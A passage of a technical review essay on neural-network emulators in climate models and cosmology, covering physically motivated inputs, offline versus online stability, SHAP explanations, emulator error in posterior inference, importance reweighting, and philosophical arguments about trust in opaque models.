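Like the two double-pendulum emulators, the networks were about equally accurate on familiar data. In the warm climate, the typical error was about 47 watts per square metre with the original inputs and 21 with the new ones. The network with the original inputs was clearly better than a simple linear regression in the cold climate but much worse in the warm one.

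Relative humidity brought most of the improvement. It alone reduced the error in the warm planet's tropics by a factor of five to ten. With all three replacements, the error there was within about 25% of the error of a network trained directly on the warm climate.

When Beucler and colleagues first replaced only the temperature input, predictions for other climates seemed to get worse. Replacing temperature helped only once they had replaced humidity too, so someone testing each idea separately would have rejected a useful change.

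The new inputs suit changes in temperature but don't protect against every kind of change. A network trained on the cold ocean planet had an error of 1,098 on a cold planet with continents, and the new inputs reduced this to 297. But a linear regression with the original inputs had a lower error, 242. When the network was trained on the planet with continents and tested on the ocean planet, the new inputs raised its error from 247 to 312.

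### What the networks learned

To find out why the new inputs helped, Beucler and colleagues applied SHAP to networks trained on the warm ocean planet. SHAP assigns each input a share of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction.

With the original inputs, the heating the network predicted at one height depended on temperature and humidity throughout the lower atmosphere. Some of this makes sense, because warm, moist air near the surface rises and affects the air above. But humidity high up also seemed to affect the predicted moistening below, which is harder to justify. Beucler and colleagues suspect that the network was relying on correlations between heights rather than on causes. With the new inputs, the predicted heating at each height depended mostly on buoyancy and humidity at about the same height.

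A physicist would find the second pattern easier to understand, but part of that pattern follows from how the inputs are defined. The plume starts near the surface, so its buoyancy at any height already includes the effect of the air below. A known formula now supplies the connection between heights, so the network no longer has to learn it. As with the pendulum emulator, the gain in explainability comes from the inputs rather than the network's own calculation.

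### Inputs that a network finds for itself

Choosing such inputs by hand requires expertise and may miss better ones. In *CERA*, Liu and O'Gorman (2025) trained a network to find them. The first part of the network compresses the temperature and moisture at each height into three latent variables, and the second part predicts the tendencies from two of them. Training penalizes differences between the distributions of these two variables in the present climate and in one 4 °C warmer. It uses temperatures and humidities from the warm climate, but not the warm climate's tendencies.

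They compared it with an ordinary network and with one that used relative humidity and buoyancy. The table shows the average $R^2$.

| Inputs | Present climate | 4 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and moisture | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Learned latent variables | 0.75 | 0.53 |

The learned variables did best on average, but the physical inputs gave more consistent results when Liu and O'Gorman repeated the training with different random seeds. In a second comparison, which included heating by radiation, the two methods did about equally well in the warm climate. In the warmer tropics, the network with physical inputs underestimated both average and extreme rainfall. The network with learned variables reproduced the heaviest rain well but predicted too few events between 40 and 300 millimetres a day.

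The learned variables have no names, so a physicist can't tell what stays the same between the two climates. Liu and O'Gorman suggest using symbolic regression to find out, but haven't done so. For now, a user must choose between somewhat better average accuracy and inputs that people understand.

### Turbulence in the ICOLMDZ model

Physical knowledge can also help a network in the climate it was trained on. In *Contribution of physical latent knowledge*, Crossouard, Thao and colleagues (2026) emulated all the parameterizations of the French atmosphere model ICOLMDZ, which take up almost half of its computing time. They simulated a year on an ocean planet, with 79 levels in each column of air, and trained two kinds of network, a dense network with about two million weights and a U-Net with about 13 million. The U-Net combines information from neighbouring levels at several scales.

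Both networks underestimated how much the tendencies varied, especially near the surface, and the dense network did worse. For the east–west wind, the dense network had an $R^2$ of 0.46, compared with 0.63 for the U-Net. ICOLMDZ records the contribution of each process separately, so Crossouard and colleagues could examine what caused the variation in three columns of air. Outside the tropics, where the dense network was least accurate, turbulence was the main cause.

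Turbulence mixes fast and slow air. In the model's equations, its effect depends on how the wind at one level differs from the wind just above and below:

$$\Delta u_l=u_{l+1}-2u_l+u_{l-1}$$

where $u_l$ is the wind at level $l$. If the winds at three successive levels are 5, 8 and 9 metres per second, the result is −2. The middle level is faster than the average of its neighbours, so mixing slows it down. Crossouard and colleagues calculated this quantity, called a Laplacian, for the two wind components, temperature and three forms of water, and added the results to the inputs. They left out the strength of the mixing, which the network still had to learn.

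| Network | $R^2$ for the east–west wind without Laplacians | $R^2$ with Laplacians | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 0.46 | 0.54 | 8.1% |
| U-Net | 0.63 | 0.67 | 5.7% |

The improvement was modest, and the dense network with Laplacians was still less accurate than the U-Net without them. But most of the gain was in the lowest ten levels, where turbulence causes the most variation, and this supports the diagnosis.

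The Laplacians also contain no new information, because they are weighted sums of winds, temperatures and moisture values the networks already received. A dense network could calculate them in its first layer. Supplying them changed the network's inductive bias by making a useful combination easier to find. As Crossouard and colleagues point out, a U-Net can calculate Laplacians naturally, which may be why it gained less.

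In a first test with continents and mountains, the Laplacians reduced the typical error in the east–west wind by about 10% for the dense network and 4% for the U-Net, but they made the U-Net's estimate of the variation worse. Errors were largest in mountain ranges such as the Himalayas and the Rockies, which the training columns hardly covered.

Crossouard and colleagues conclude that the added physics makes the networks less of a black box. Their experiments show better accuracy, but they didn't test interpretability. They could have done so by changing the curvature of the wind profile and checking whether the network responded as the turbulence equations require. They did explain the simulation by separating its tendencies into known processes, and they used the result to identify which input to add. But this didn't make the inner workings of either network easier to understand.

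### From stored data to a running climate model

All the results so far come from offline tests, in which the network receives stored atmospheric states and researchers compare its outputs with stored tendencies. Online, the network runs inside the climate model, and its output changes the atmosphere that it receives as its next input. With a 30-minute step, this happens 17,520 times a year. As *A Framework for Hybrid Physics-AI Coupled Ocean Models* (2025) explains, the network keeps producing states that were absent from its training data. An offline test can't reveal this, because the stored states don't depend on the network's mistakes.

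In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) measured the difference for a network that emulates the formation of cloud droplets, ice, rain and snow. They trained it on 12 days of a global simulation with five-kilometre cells and ran it inside ICON, a German climate model, with 80-kilometre cells. They varied the numbers of training examples and network weights and recorded how long each simulation ran before it became unstable. The table shows some of the results.

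| Training examples | Weights | Offline $R^2$ | Time before instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 340,248 | 0.674 | 5 days |
| 20 million | 6,712 | 0.681 | 2 months |
| 20 million | 87,504 | 0.713 | 2 years |
| 5 million | 340,248 | 0.722 | 1.3 years |
| 10 million | 340,248 | 0.733 | 6 years |
| 20 million | 340,248 | 0.742 | At least 10 years |

Sarauer and colleagues conclude that offline skill isn't a good measure of online stability. In this table, though, simulations with better scores lasted longer, with one exception in the middle. Even so, nobody could have predicted from the scores how long a simulation would last. Of two networks with similar scores, 0.722 and 0.742, one failed after 1.3 years and the other ran for a decade.

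In other experiments, offline scores did not even predict which network would do best online. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested six network designs based on the winning entries in a competition to emulate small-scale atmospheric processes. Adding extra inputs, such as the tendencies from earlier time steps, improved the offline scores of all six. With these inputs, the design with the best offline scores crashed within ten simulated days online, while another, which had drifted badly without them, had the lowest online temperature errors.

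### Whether physical inputs keep a simulation stable

Physical inputs help with stability but don't ensure it. The most direct evidence comes from *Navigating the Noise*, in which Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 2,970 networks, 330 for each of nine setups, and ran them inside a climate model for up to a year. Networks that received relative humidity were less likely to crash than those that received the amount of water vapour. Lin and colleagues found that it may take about a hundred networks per setup to detect such differences reliably. The competition study used only three, so its results for particular designs are less certain.

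All the networks in the competition study received relative humidity, and some still crashed or drifted. Sarauer and colleagues achieved ten stable years with ordinary temperature and water amounts as inputs by placing physical limits on the output. Their simulations crashed within days unless a rule kept every form of water from becoming negative. That rule let them run for several years, and a second rule against unusually large tendencies extended that to ten. The corrections typically affected fewer than 0.1% of grid points at each step.

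Another physical rule, which required the network to conserve water exactly in every cell, led the simulation to put clouds at the wrong heights, although it stayed stable. The rule was physically wrong because rain falls from one cell to the next, so the original scheme conserves water only over a whole column of air.

A stable simulation doesn't necessarily produce a realistic climate either. The ten-year simulation reproduced the observed climate about as well as the conventional scheme. All the training data came from late January and early February. After tuning, the network's mismatch with observations equalled the conventional scheme's in January but was more than twice as large in July. Sarauer and colleagues suspect that the network had learned patterns specific to January, but they would need training data from July to confirm this.

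Emulators can also deal with unfamiliar states in other ways. *Beyond the Training Data* (2025) describes a network that predicts its own error and is replaced by a conventional scheme when that error is likely to be large. Its developers also added noise to the training inputs, as Liu, Sanborn and colleagues did for planetary orbits, and their simulations remained stable for at least 20 years.

None of these online experiments tested Beucler and colleagues' goal of an emulator that works in a much warmer climate. The 2023 study ran its networks under the same conditions as the training simulation, and the ICON and competition studies used sea temperatures close to today's. The evidence that physical inputs help in a much warmer climate therefore still comes only from offline tests.

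### A mistake that an explanation exposed

In one case, examining what a network had learned led to a better simulation. Heuer and colleagues used detailed simulations of the tropical Atlantic to train several models to predict how convection (the rising of warm, moist air) moves heat, moisture and momentum. A U-Net had the best offline score, but SHAP showed that it relied heavily on the rain and snow already in the air, which meant it was predicting convection partly from the rain that convection produces.

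Using rain and snow as inputs works on stored data, where rain and convection occur together, but it is risky online, where the network's own output influences how much rain there is. Heuer and colleagues removed both inputs and retrained the network. The new network scored lower offline but was much more stable in ICON and ran for the full 180 days of the test. It also reproduced average and extreme rainfall better than the conventional scheme, although it smoothed the pattern of average rainfall too much.

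Held-out testing would have selected the worse network here, and an explanation helped the researchers avoid it. SHAP showed which inputs mattered, but the researchers had to know that rain is a result of convection to recognize the mistake. They also needed the online run to confirm that removing those inputs helped.

### Why climate scientists withhold trust

*How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* (Schmidt, Benson and colleagues, 2026) asks why climate scientists rarely use emulators. Of 60 papers examined that cited ACE2, an emulator of the whole atmosphere, only two used it to learn something new about the climate, and more than half merely mentioned it. ACE2 was published only in 2025, so more uses may follow, but the paper describes the same pattern for emulators in general.

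They draw their reasons from the literature and their own experience in both fields, not from a new survey. The table lists the main reasons, with an assessment of whether explainability would address them.

| Reason for not using an emulator | Would explainability answer it? |
|---|---|
| Its assumptions and limits are unclear | Largely |
| It may fail in a different climate | Partly, by showing which inputs leave their usual range |
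| Its uncertainty is unknown | Only a little, since this requires measuring errors |
| Its advantage over existing methods is unclear | No, this requires a comparison on the user's own problem |
| It solves the wrong problem, for example by giving daily values when wind-power planners need finer timing | No |
| It is difficult to install or poorly documented | No |

Explainability would mainly help with the first two. These matter because nobody can check a projection for 2080 against observations today, so scientists have to rely on their reasons for believing the model. Climate scientists also tend to prefer familiar models whose weaknesses they know, and the weaknesses of an explainable emulator would at least be easier to learn.

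Even a fully explained emulator could lack an essential feedback. Schmidt and colleagues note that emulators don't explicitly represent feedbacks such as the melting of sea ice, which exposes dark water that absorbs more sunlight. If the training data hardly include a feedback, an explanation might reveal that the emulator lacks it, but somebody would still have to add it.

Under their checklist, developers should choose physically meaningful inputs, explain which of them should drive the output, and state when users shouldn't trust the emulator. They don't have to explain the network's internal calculations. Relative humidity and buoyancy meet the first two requirements well, and they make the third easier to meet because users can check whether the values of these inputs are still in the training range.

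One of the two practical uses of ACE2 shows how scientists can come to trust an emulator without understanding how it works internally. A team studying how tropical cyclones form first checked that ACE2 reproduced the known relationship between cyclones and the surrounding atmosphere reasonably well. They then used it to study how a type of tropical wave affects cyclone formation, and ACE2 gave a more robust result than observations alone.

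## Trusting an emulator by measuring its errors

Researchers studying tropical cyclones with ACE2 checked its output but did not examine its inner workings. Many scientists would say that such checks are enough, and that they can rely on an emulator without understanding it if they know how large its errors are and how those errors affect the final result. But the average size of the errors doesn't determine how far they shift a posterior.

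### A small error in 400 channels

Suppose radio astronomers measure a constant signal in 400 frequency channels, each with independent noise of size $\sigma$. Averaging the channels reduces the uncertainty to $\sigma/\sqrt{400}=0.05\,\sigma$. Their emulator predicts the signal in each channel with an error of $0.05\,\sigma$.

If the error is the same in every channel, averaging doesn't reduce it, and the estimate is off by $0.05\,\sigma$, a full standard deviation of the posterior. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel. The average error is about $0.05\,\sigma/20=0.0025\,\sigma$, so the estimate shifts by only a twentieth of the posterior's standard deviation.

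A held-out test that reports the typical error per channel would give 5% whether the errors are shared or independent. Shared errors do more harm as the amount of data grows. With 1,600 channels, a shared error would shift the estimate by two standard deviations, while independent errors would still shift it by about 0.05 standard deviations.

### A dispute over the signal from early hydrogen

Astronomers face this problem with the radio signal from hydrogen in the early universe. A hydrogen atom emits or absorbs 21-centimetre radio waves when its electron's spin flips relative to its proton's. Light from the first stars changed how often this happened, so the strength of the signal at different times could reveal what those stars were like. Nobody has confirmed a detection yet, but several instruments are looking for the signal's average across the whole sky. Their expected noise is about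 25 millikelvins (mK, a measure of brightness).

Detailed simulations of the signal take hours for each choice of parameters, so researchers rely on emulators. A simpler program called ARES takes only seconds, which makes it possible to compute a posterior with and without an emulator. Dorigo Jones, Rapetti and colleagues (2023), in *Validating posteriors obtained by an emulator when jointly-fitting mock data*, did this with globalemu, a widely used neural-network emulator. They invented data from a known signal, added noise and compared the two posteriors using

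$$\text{emulator bias}=\frac{|\mu_{\rm emulator}-\mu_{\rm simulation}|}{\sigma_{\rm simulation}}$$

where each $\mu$ is the average value of a parameter in a posterior and $\sigma_{\rm simulation}$ is the standard deviation in the posterior from ARES. Their emulator had an average error of 1.25 mK, or 5% of the expected noise. At that noise level, the bias exceeded one for some parameters, and they concluded that the posteriors were inconsistent.

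Bevins, the lead developer of globalemu, disagreed. His paper with Gessey-Jones and Handley, *On the accuracy of posterior recovery with neural network emulators* (2025), derived a limit on how much an emulator's error can change a posterior. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\rm KL}$, which is zero if two posteriors are identical and grows as they differ more. If the emulator shifts a Gaussian posterior by $d$ standard deviations without changing its width, the divergence is $d^2/2$.

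Their derivation treats the emulator's errors in all the channels as one pattern. Part of this pattern may look like the effect of changing the parameters, and only that part, $\epsilon_\parallel$, moves the posterior. The rest looks like nothing the parameters could produce. Since a part can't be larger than the whole,

$$D_{\rm KL}=\frac{|\epsilon_\parallel|^2}{2\sigma^2}\ \le\ \frac{N_d}{2}\left(\frac{\rm RMSE}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

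where $N_d$ is the number of data points and RMSE is the emulator's typical error per point. For 100 data points, an error of up to 14% of the noise keeps the divergence below one.

The 400-channel example reaches this limit exactly if all channels share the same error. The formula gives $200\times0.05^2=0.5$, which is the divergence for a shift of one standard deviation. If the errors are independent, the true divergence is about 0.001, but the formula still gives 0.5 because it depends only on the size of the errors, not their pattern.

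The derivation assumes that the predictions change in proportion to the parameters near the best fit, that the noise is Gaussian and independent between channels, and that the emulator's error hardly varies across the posterior. Researchers who use the formula also have to assume that the emulator's average error on test signals is close to its error where the posterior lies. The two can differ greatly. The emulator that Bevins and colleagues used had an average error of 0.99 mK, but its error was above 3.14 mK for 5% of the test signals and reached 26 mK for the worst.

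Keeping the divergence below one is also a fairly loose standard, because it allows a single parameter to shift by up to 1.4 standard deviations, more than was acceptable in the earlier study.

Bevins and colleagues then repeated the comparison with ARES at four noise levels, using 490 data points and eight parameters:

| Noise | Average emulator error as a share of the noise | Limit on the divergence | Estimated divergence | Range of the estimate |
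|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mK | 20% | 9.60 | 0.25 | 0 to 4.70 |
| 25 mK | 4% | 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 4.07 |
| 50 mK | 2% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 to 1.71 |
| 250 mK | 0.4% | 0.004 | 0.08 | 0.06 to 1.86 |

They concluded that an emulator can recover the posterior accurately even if its error is about 20% of the noise. The estimated divergences support this only weakly, because their ranges are so wide. A true divergence can't be negative, and one of 4.7 would allow a parameter to shift by three standard deviations. At 250 mK, the estimate is above the theoretical limit, probably because the neural networks that produced it aren't accurate enough to measure such a small divergence.

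The shifts in individual parameters are better evidence. At 5 mK, the largest emulator bias was 0.69 and the average was 0.33. At 250 mK, the average was 0.04. So the emulator did well on this signal, even where the formula did not guarantee it. But Bevins and colleagues tested only one true signal, and the emulator might be much less accurate for a signal with different parameters.

It is still unclear why the two teams got different results. The earlier team had turned off two of globalemu's preparation steps. One subtracts the part of the signal that depends on cosmology, not stars, so that the network doesn't have to learn it. The average error over six training runs was 1.23 ± 0.16 mK with both steps and 1.36 ± 0.08 mK without them. That difference seems too small to explain the disagreement. The earlier analysis also included data on the brightness of galaxies, which makes the comparison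 harder.

Another clue is that the earlier posteriors for 50 mK of noise resembled the later ones for 25 mK. If the noise in the earlier analysis was effectively lower than the stated 50 mK, the emulator's error was more than 5% of that noise. Bevins and colleagues report the resemblance but don't draw this conclusion.

More accurate emulators may make the dispute less important. *The Wrath of KAN* (2025) describes one with an average error of 0.40 mK on its own test signals, which is 1.6% of a 25 mK noise level. With 490 data points, this error would shift any parameter by at most about 0.35 standard deviations, if the formula's assumptions held.

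### Emulator error in the KiDS-1000 analysis

Researchers can also include the emulator's error in the uncertainty of the result. Giblin, Harnois-Déraps and colleagues (2026) did this in *KiDS-1000*, an analysis of 21 million galaxies. Matter bends the light of galaxies behind it, which slightly distorts their apparent shapes, so cosmologists can use the pattern of distortions to measure how strongly matter clumps. Giblin and colleagues measured the pattern twice, the second time after limiting the density of the densest regions, and combined the two measurements.

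Nobody has an accurate formula for the second measurement, so they trained emulators on simulations of 26 universes with different parameters. To measure the errors, they left out one universe at a time, trained on the other 25 and predicted the missing one. They averaged the squared errors over the 12 universes nearest the centre of the parameter range and added the result to the variance of each data point:

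$$\text{total variance}_i=\text{survey variance}_i+\text{average of }(\text{emulated}_i-\text{simulated}_i)^2$$

This increased the variances by only a few per cent. Without the emulator error, the estimates of the cosmological parameters stayed consistent, but the best-fitting model no longer matched the data acceptably. The uncertainty in $S_8$, a measure of clumping, fell from 3.7% to 3.1%.

The limit on how strongly black holes and exploding stars push gas around also became much tighter. This movement mainly affects small scales, where the emulator is least accurate for the second measurement. Without the added variance, the analysis treats the emulator's small-scale predictions as exact, so some of the extra precision may be false.

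Adding variance to each data point separately treats the emulator's errors as independent. In the 400-channel example, it would increase the assumed noise in each channel by about 0.1%, which would not account for a shared error that shifts the result by one standard deviation. If the astronomers knew the error was shared, they would have to increase the uncertainty of the final estimate by 41%.

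Giblin and colleagues acknowledge that errors at different angular scales could be related, but 26 universes were too few to measure the relationships well. They also tried using the uncertainty that their emulators calculate for each prediction, which includes relationships between scales and varies with the parameters. The results agreed with the main analysis and were somewhat more precise, but the calculation took 3.5 times as long and was sometimes unstable. The agreement suggests that related errors did little harm here. However, the emulators calculate this uncertainty by assuming that the output varies smoothly between the 26 universes, so the comparison isn't a fully independent check.

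Other emulators also predict their own uncertainty. For example, the networks in *From ANN to BNN* (2025) return a range of predictions for the 21-centimetre signal instead of a single one, and the paper includes that range when estimating the parameters.

The poor fit in the KiDS-1000 test was a useful warning whether or not anyone found the value of $S_8$ surprising. But a poor fit reveals only the part of the emulator's error that changing the parameters can't reproduce. In the 400-channel example, a shared error produces a wrong estimate but a good fit.

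An emulator's measured error also depends on which simulations it is compared with. *Cubic Galileon Gravity on Nonlinear Scales with Hi-COLA for LSST Year 1* (Zanoletti, Sen Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an emulator for a theory of modified gravity. At the central parameter values, it was within about 2% of the fast, approximate simulations used to train it but only within about 5% of full simulations. Testing it only on held-out runs of the fast code would have missed much of the error. The team therefore also tested the whole inference on synthetic survey data based on full simulations. The inference recovered the parameters without bias once they excluded the small scales most affected by gas.

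### Ranking the inputs and checking the posterior

*Physically Consistent Parameter Inference* (Alda, Asorey and colleagues, 2026) combines error measurements with an analysis of what the emulator has learned. It emulates the likelihood in three problems from particle physics and cosmology. Each emulator adds up the outputs of many decision trees, which divide the parameter ranges into boxes and assign a number to each box. The total is $\chi^2$, which is $-2$ times the logarithm of the likelihood, so a lower value means a better match with the data.

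They used Shapley values to find out how much each parameter contributed to the output. These values come from game theory, where they divide a payment fairly among players who earned it together. For parameter $j$ out of $n$, the value is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{j\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

where $f(S)$ is the prediction using only the parameters in the set $S$, and the sum runs over every set that doesn't contain $j$. The formula adds the parameters one at a time in every possible order and averages the change that $j$ makes.

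Suppose an emulator has two parameters and an average prediction of 10. The prediction is 14 if only the first parameter is known, 12 if only the second is known, and 20 if both are known. The first parameter adds 4 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 6. The second adds 2 or 6, so its value is 4. The two values sum to 10, the difference between the full prediction and the average prediction.

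Shapley values divide up the emulator's prediction without using the simulation's answer, so they would account for the prediction just as exactly if the correct answer were 50. Climate scientists used SHAP, a method based on these values, to discover that a network was relying on rain to predict convection.

In all three problems, Alda and colleagues found that the ranking of the parameters matched what physicists would expect. They also took samples from the emulated posteriors and compared them with the exact likelihood:

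| Problem | Parameters | Points used for training | Comparison with the exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected decays of B mesons | 3 | 26,000 | Typical difference in $\chi^2$ of 1.4 in the region that matters most |
| A hypothetical light particle | 7 | 2,500 | About 40% of the samples had a large exact $\chi^2$ |
| Dark energy | 4 | 250,000 to 500,000 | Posteriors statistically indistinguishable |

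The second problem shows how little the ranking establishes. The Belle II experiment has found more decays of one kind than expected, and an undiscovered particle that escapes the detector could explain them. The particle's mass ranked as the most important parameter, followed by two that control how strongly it interacts with ordinary matter. This makes physical sense, because the decay can't produce a particle that is too heavy. Yet other experiments exclude about 40% of the parameter combinations sampled from the emulated posterior, because those experiments would have detected the particle.

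The emulator also passed its held-out tests. One set of trees rejects points that fit the data badly, and a second set predicts $\chi^2$ for the rest. The first set kept 96% of the good points but also 16% of the bad ones. The second set was trained only on good points, so it probably gave many of the bad ones a low $\chi^2$. If bad points greatly outnumber good ones, even 16% of them can take up a large part of the posterior.

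Alda and colleagues still call this emulator a statistically faithful replacement for the exact likelihood in the region that sets the limits. They base this on the other 60% of the samples, where the emulated $\chi^2$ was too high by a nearly constant 1.8. A constant offset doesn't affect the posterior, so the description is reasonable for those samples, but not for the whole posterior if the excluded points remain in it.

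The dark-energy problem provides the best evidence for trusting one of these emulators. The exact likelihood takes so little computing that the same sampling procedure was run with the emulator and with three exact versions of the calculation, and all four posteriors agreed. This test compares the emulator directly with the calculation it replaces, in the region where the answer lies, and the posteriors could easily have disagreed.

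By contrast, the ranking averages over the full range of parameters. Alda and colleagues explain that values far from the best fit, where $\chi^2$ rises steeply, dominate the ranking. An emulator could therefore produce a sensible ranking and still be wrong in the small region that contains the posterior.

Comparing the emulated and exact posteriors also can't reveal mistakes that affect both. According to the paper's text, adding information from the cosmic microwave background reduces the uncertainty in $w_a$, which describes how dark energy changes over time, from about 0.42 to 0.045, but a table of the same results gives 0.24. The table's value is hard to reconcile with the analysis as described, because the added information alone has an uncertainty of 0.05 for $w_a$. Both posteriors use this information, so a mistake of this kind would affect both.

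The check was also easy in the dark-energy problem because the exact analysis was already fast. The emulator took between 4.8 and 7.4 seconds to produce a posterior, and the fastest exact version took between 27 and 82 seconds when the microwave background was left out. Researchers usually build emulators because they can't run the exact analysis at all, so the check is harder in the cases that need it most.

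### Correcting the samples with the exact likelihood

There is a less demanding way to use the exact likelihood. Researchers sample the emulated posterior, calculate the exact likelihood for only those samples and give each one a weight:

$$w_i\ \propto\ \frac{L_{\rm exact}(\theta_i)}{L_{\rm emulated}(\theta_i)}$$

This method is called importance sampling. In general, as *Parallel adaptive reweighting importance sampling for Bayesian astrophysics* (2026) explains, each sample's weight is its probability under the target posterior divided by its probability under the distribution it was drawn from. Here the prior is the same in both, so it cancels. Samples count for less if the emulator made them too likely and for more if it made them too unlikely. With enough samples, the weighted posterior approaches the exact one, provided the emulator hasn't missed any part of it.

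If a few samples have most of the weight, the others contribute almost nothing. The effective sample size measures this:

$$N_{\rm eff}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Four samples with equal weights have an effective sample size of four. If one sample has 97% of the weight and the other three have 1% each, the effective sample size is about 1.06.

How well the method works depends on how far the emulator has moved the posterior. The table applies to a bell-shaped posterior for one parameter, assuming the emulated posterior has the right width.

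| Shift in standard deviations | Effective share of the samples | Exact evaluations for 10,000 effective samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 13,000 |
| 1 | 37% | 27,000 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 550,000 |
| 3 | 0.01% | 81 million |

A shift of one standard deviation would seriously distort a result but is fairly easy to correct. Correcting a shift of three standard deviations would usually take more computing than running the full analysis with the simulation. With several parameters, the losses in efficiency multiply.

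*Simulation-based inference with neural posterior estimation applied to X-ray spectral fitting* (2025) applies the correction to a neural network that estimates the posterior directly from a spectrum, the amount of X-ray light an object emits at each energy. The correction works the same way as it does for an emulator, although this network doesn't emulate the spectrum. The exact likelihood is known, and the paper corrects the network's posterior by evaluating that likelihood between 200,000 and 400,000 times. This is practical only because each evaluation is fast.

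For a similar network that analyses gravitational waves, *BilbyFlow* (2026) regards an effective share of 1% or more as good. At 1%, reaching 10,000 effective samples takes a million exact evaluations. If each evaluation needed a three-hour simulation, this would take more than 300 years of computing time, although the work could be split across many computers.

A large effective sample size doesn't guarantee a correct result either. *Efficient Standard Siren Cosmological Inference with Posterior Reuse* (2026) describes attempts to turn the posterior from one gravitational-wave analysis into the posterior for another. One attempt worked well because the two posteriors were very similar. Another reached the target of 5,000 effective samples but failed a test of agreement because a few samples dominated.

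The weights can't add samples where the emulator produced none. In the search for the light particle, reweighting would give almost no weight to the 40% of samples that other experiments exclude, but it couldn't restore any good points that the first stage had rejected. Calculating the weights requires only the exact $\chi^2$, which Alda and colleagues had already calculated for the samples in their check. At 1.85 seconds each, 10,000 exact evaluations would take about five hours on one processor core.

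*Flow Matching for Fast Posterior Sampling in Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) notes that Dax and colleagues found in 2023 that a low effective share could also flag out-of-distribution data in gravitational-wave analyses.

For some simulations, the correction is impractical. The KiDS-1000 emulators were trained on 26 simulated universes, each with 50 simulated versions of the survey to average out random variation. Reweighting even 1,000 samples in the same way would require simulating 1,000 universes, about 38 times as many as in the training set. The random variation left after averaging would also make the likelihood inexact.

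### Checking results that nobody doubts

Hogg and Villar worried that if one of two experiments gave a surprising result, researchers would re-run only that one with the full simulation. Reweighting helps because it takes less computing. If it took a tenth as much as a full re-analysis, the computing needed for 19 full re-analyses in the earlier example would be enough to reweight 190 of the 200 results. The field would no longer have to choose between testing surprising results and expected ones.

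In the study of neutrino decays, for example, Franco Abellán could fully check only the striking result with the simulation, because a single prediction for either of the other two scenarios could take tens of core-hours. Reweighting 300 samples at 20 core-hours each would take 6,000 core-hours, less than the full check of the striking result took. If the emulator was accurate, about 15 of those samples would lie above a 95% upper limit, which is enough for a rough check of the limit.

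Researchers would have to make this check routine and decide in advance what counts as failure, as Gambhir and colleagues advise for inspecting a model. After a failed check, someone has to build a better emulator or run a full analysis, and surprising results may again get priority. But researchers would at least know that an unsurprising result had failed the check.

Including emulator error in the uncertainty also treats both kinds of result alike, and needs no new simulations once the tests are done. But it is less effective at finding a particular fault. Giblin and colleagues averaged the error over 12 universes, so a large error at one combination of parameters might hardly change the average. If that error moved the answer towards the expected value, the result would still look sound.

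So Hogg and Villar's objection is much weaker when it is practical to compute the exact likelihood for hundreds or thousands of samples. It remains strong for large simulations with random initial conditions, where they thought finite testing was least adequate.

### Whether a reliable process needs to be understood

Philosophers have debated whether good error measurements can replace understanding. In *Grounds for Trust*, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) argued that scientists can be justified in trusting a computer simulation even if nobody can follow all its steps, as long as the process is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their evidence for reliability included tests against known answers, agreement between different models, a record of past successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. The same argument can be made for emulators.

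Emily Sullivan (2022) argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a model is a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent, which she called link uncertainty. She held that a model's opacity often does not prevent such learning. On this view, an opaque model with good evidence behind it can be more useful than a transparent one without it.

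An emulator is linked to the world through the simulation it approximates. Researchers can test the emulator against the simulation by comparing posteriors or reweighting samples. The simulation's link to the world depends on its physics and on observations, and reading the emulator's weights would do little to strengthen that link.

The best reply is that a process is reliable only under certain conditions, and scientists have to know whether the next case meets them. This is a version of the generality problem, an old objection in the theory of knowledge that the same result can belong to many types of process, some reliable and some not. The emulator for the light particle reliably predicted $\chi^2$ for held-out points that fit the data well, but it was unreliable as a source of posterior samples. Scientists couldn't tell from its good test scores which description applied to the published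 result.

More tests can often settle this, as the exact likelihood did for that emulator. When such tests are impractical, scientists need another reason to think that the new case resembles the old ones. Knowing how the emulator works could give them one, for example if its design guarantees the same answer for two cases that differ only in scale. Durán and Formanek could accept this because they count expert knowledge as evidence of reliability, and Sullivan could count it as part of the evidence for the link. All three can therefore agree that understanding sometimes helps while denying that trust always requires it.
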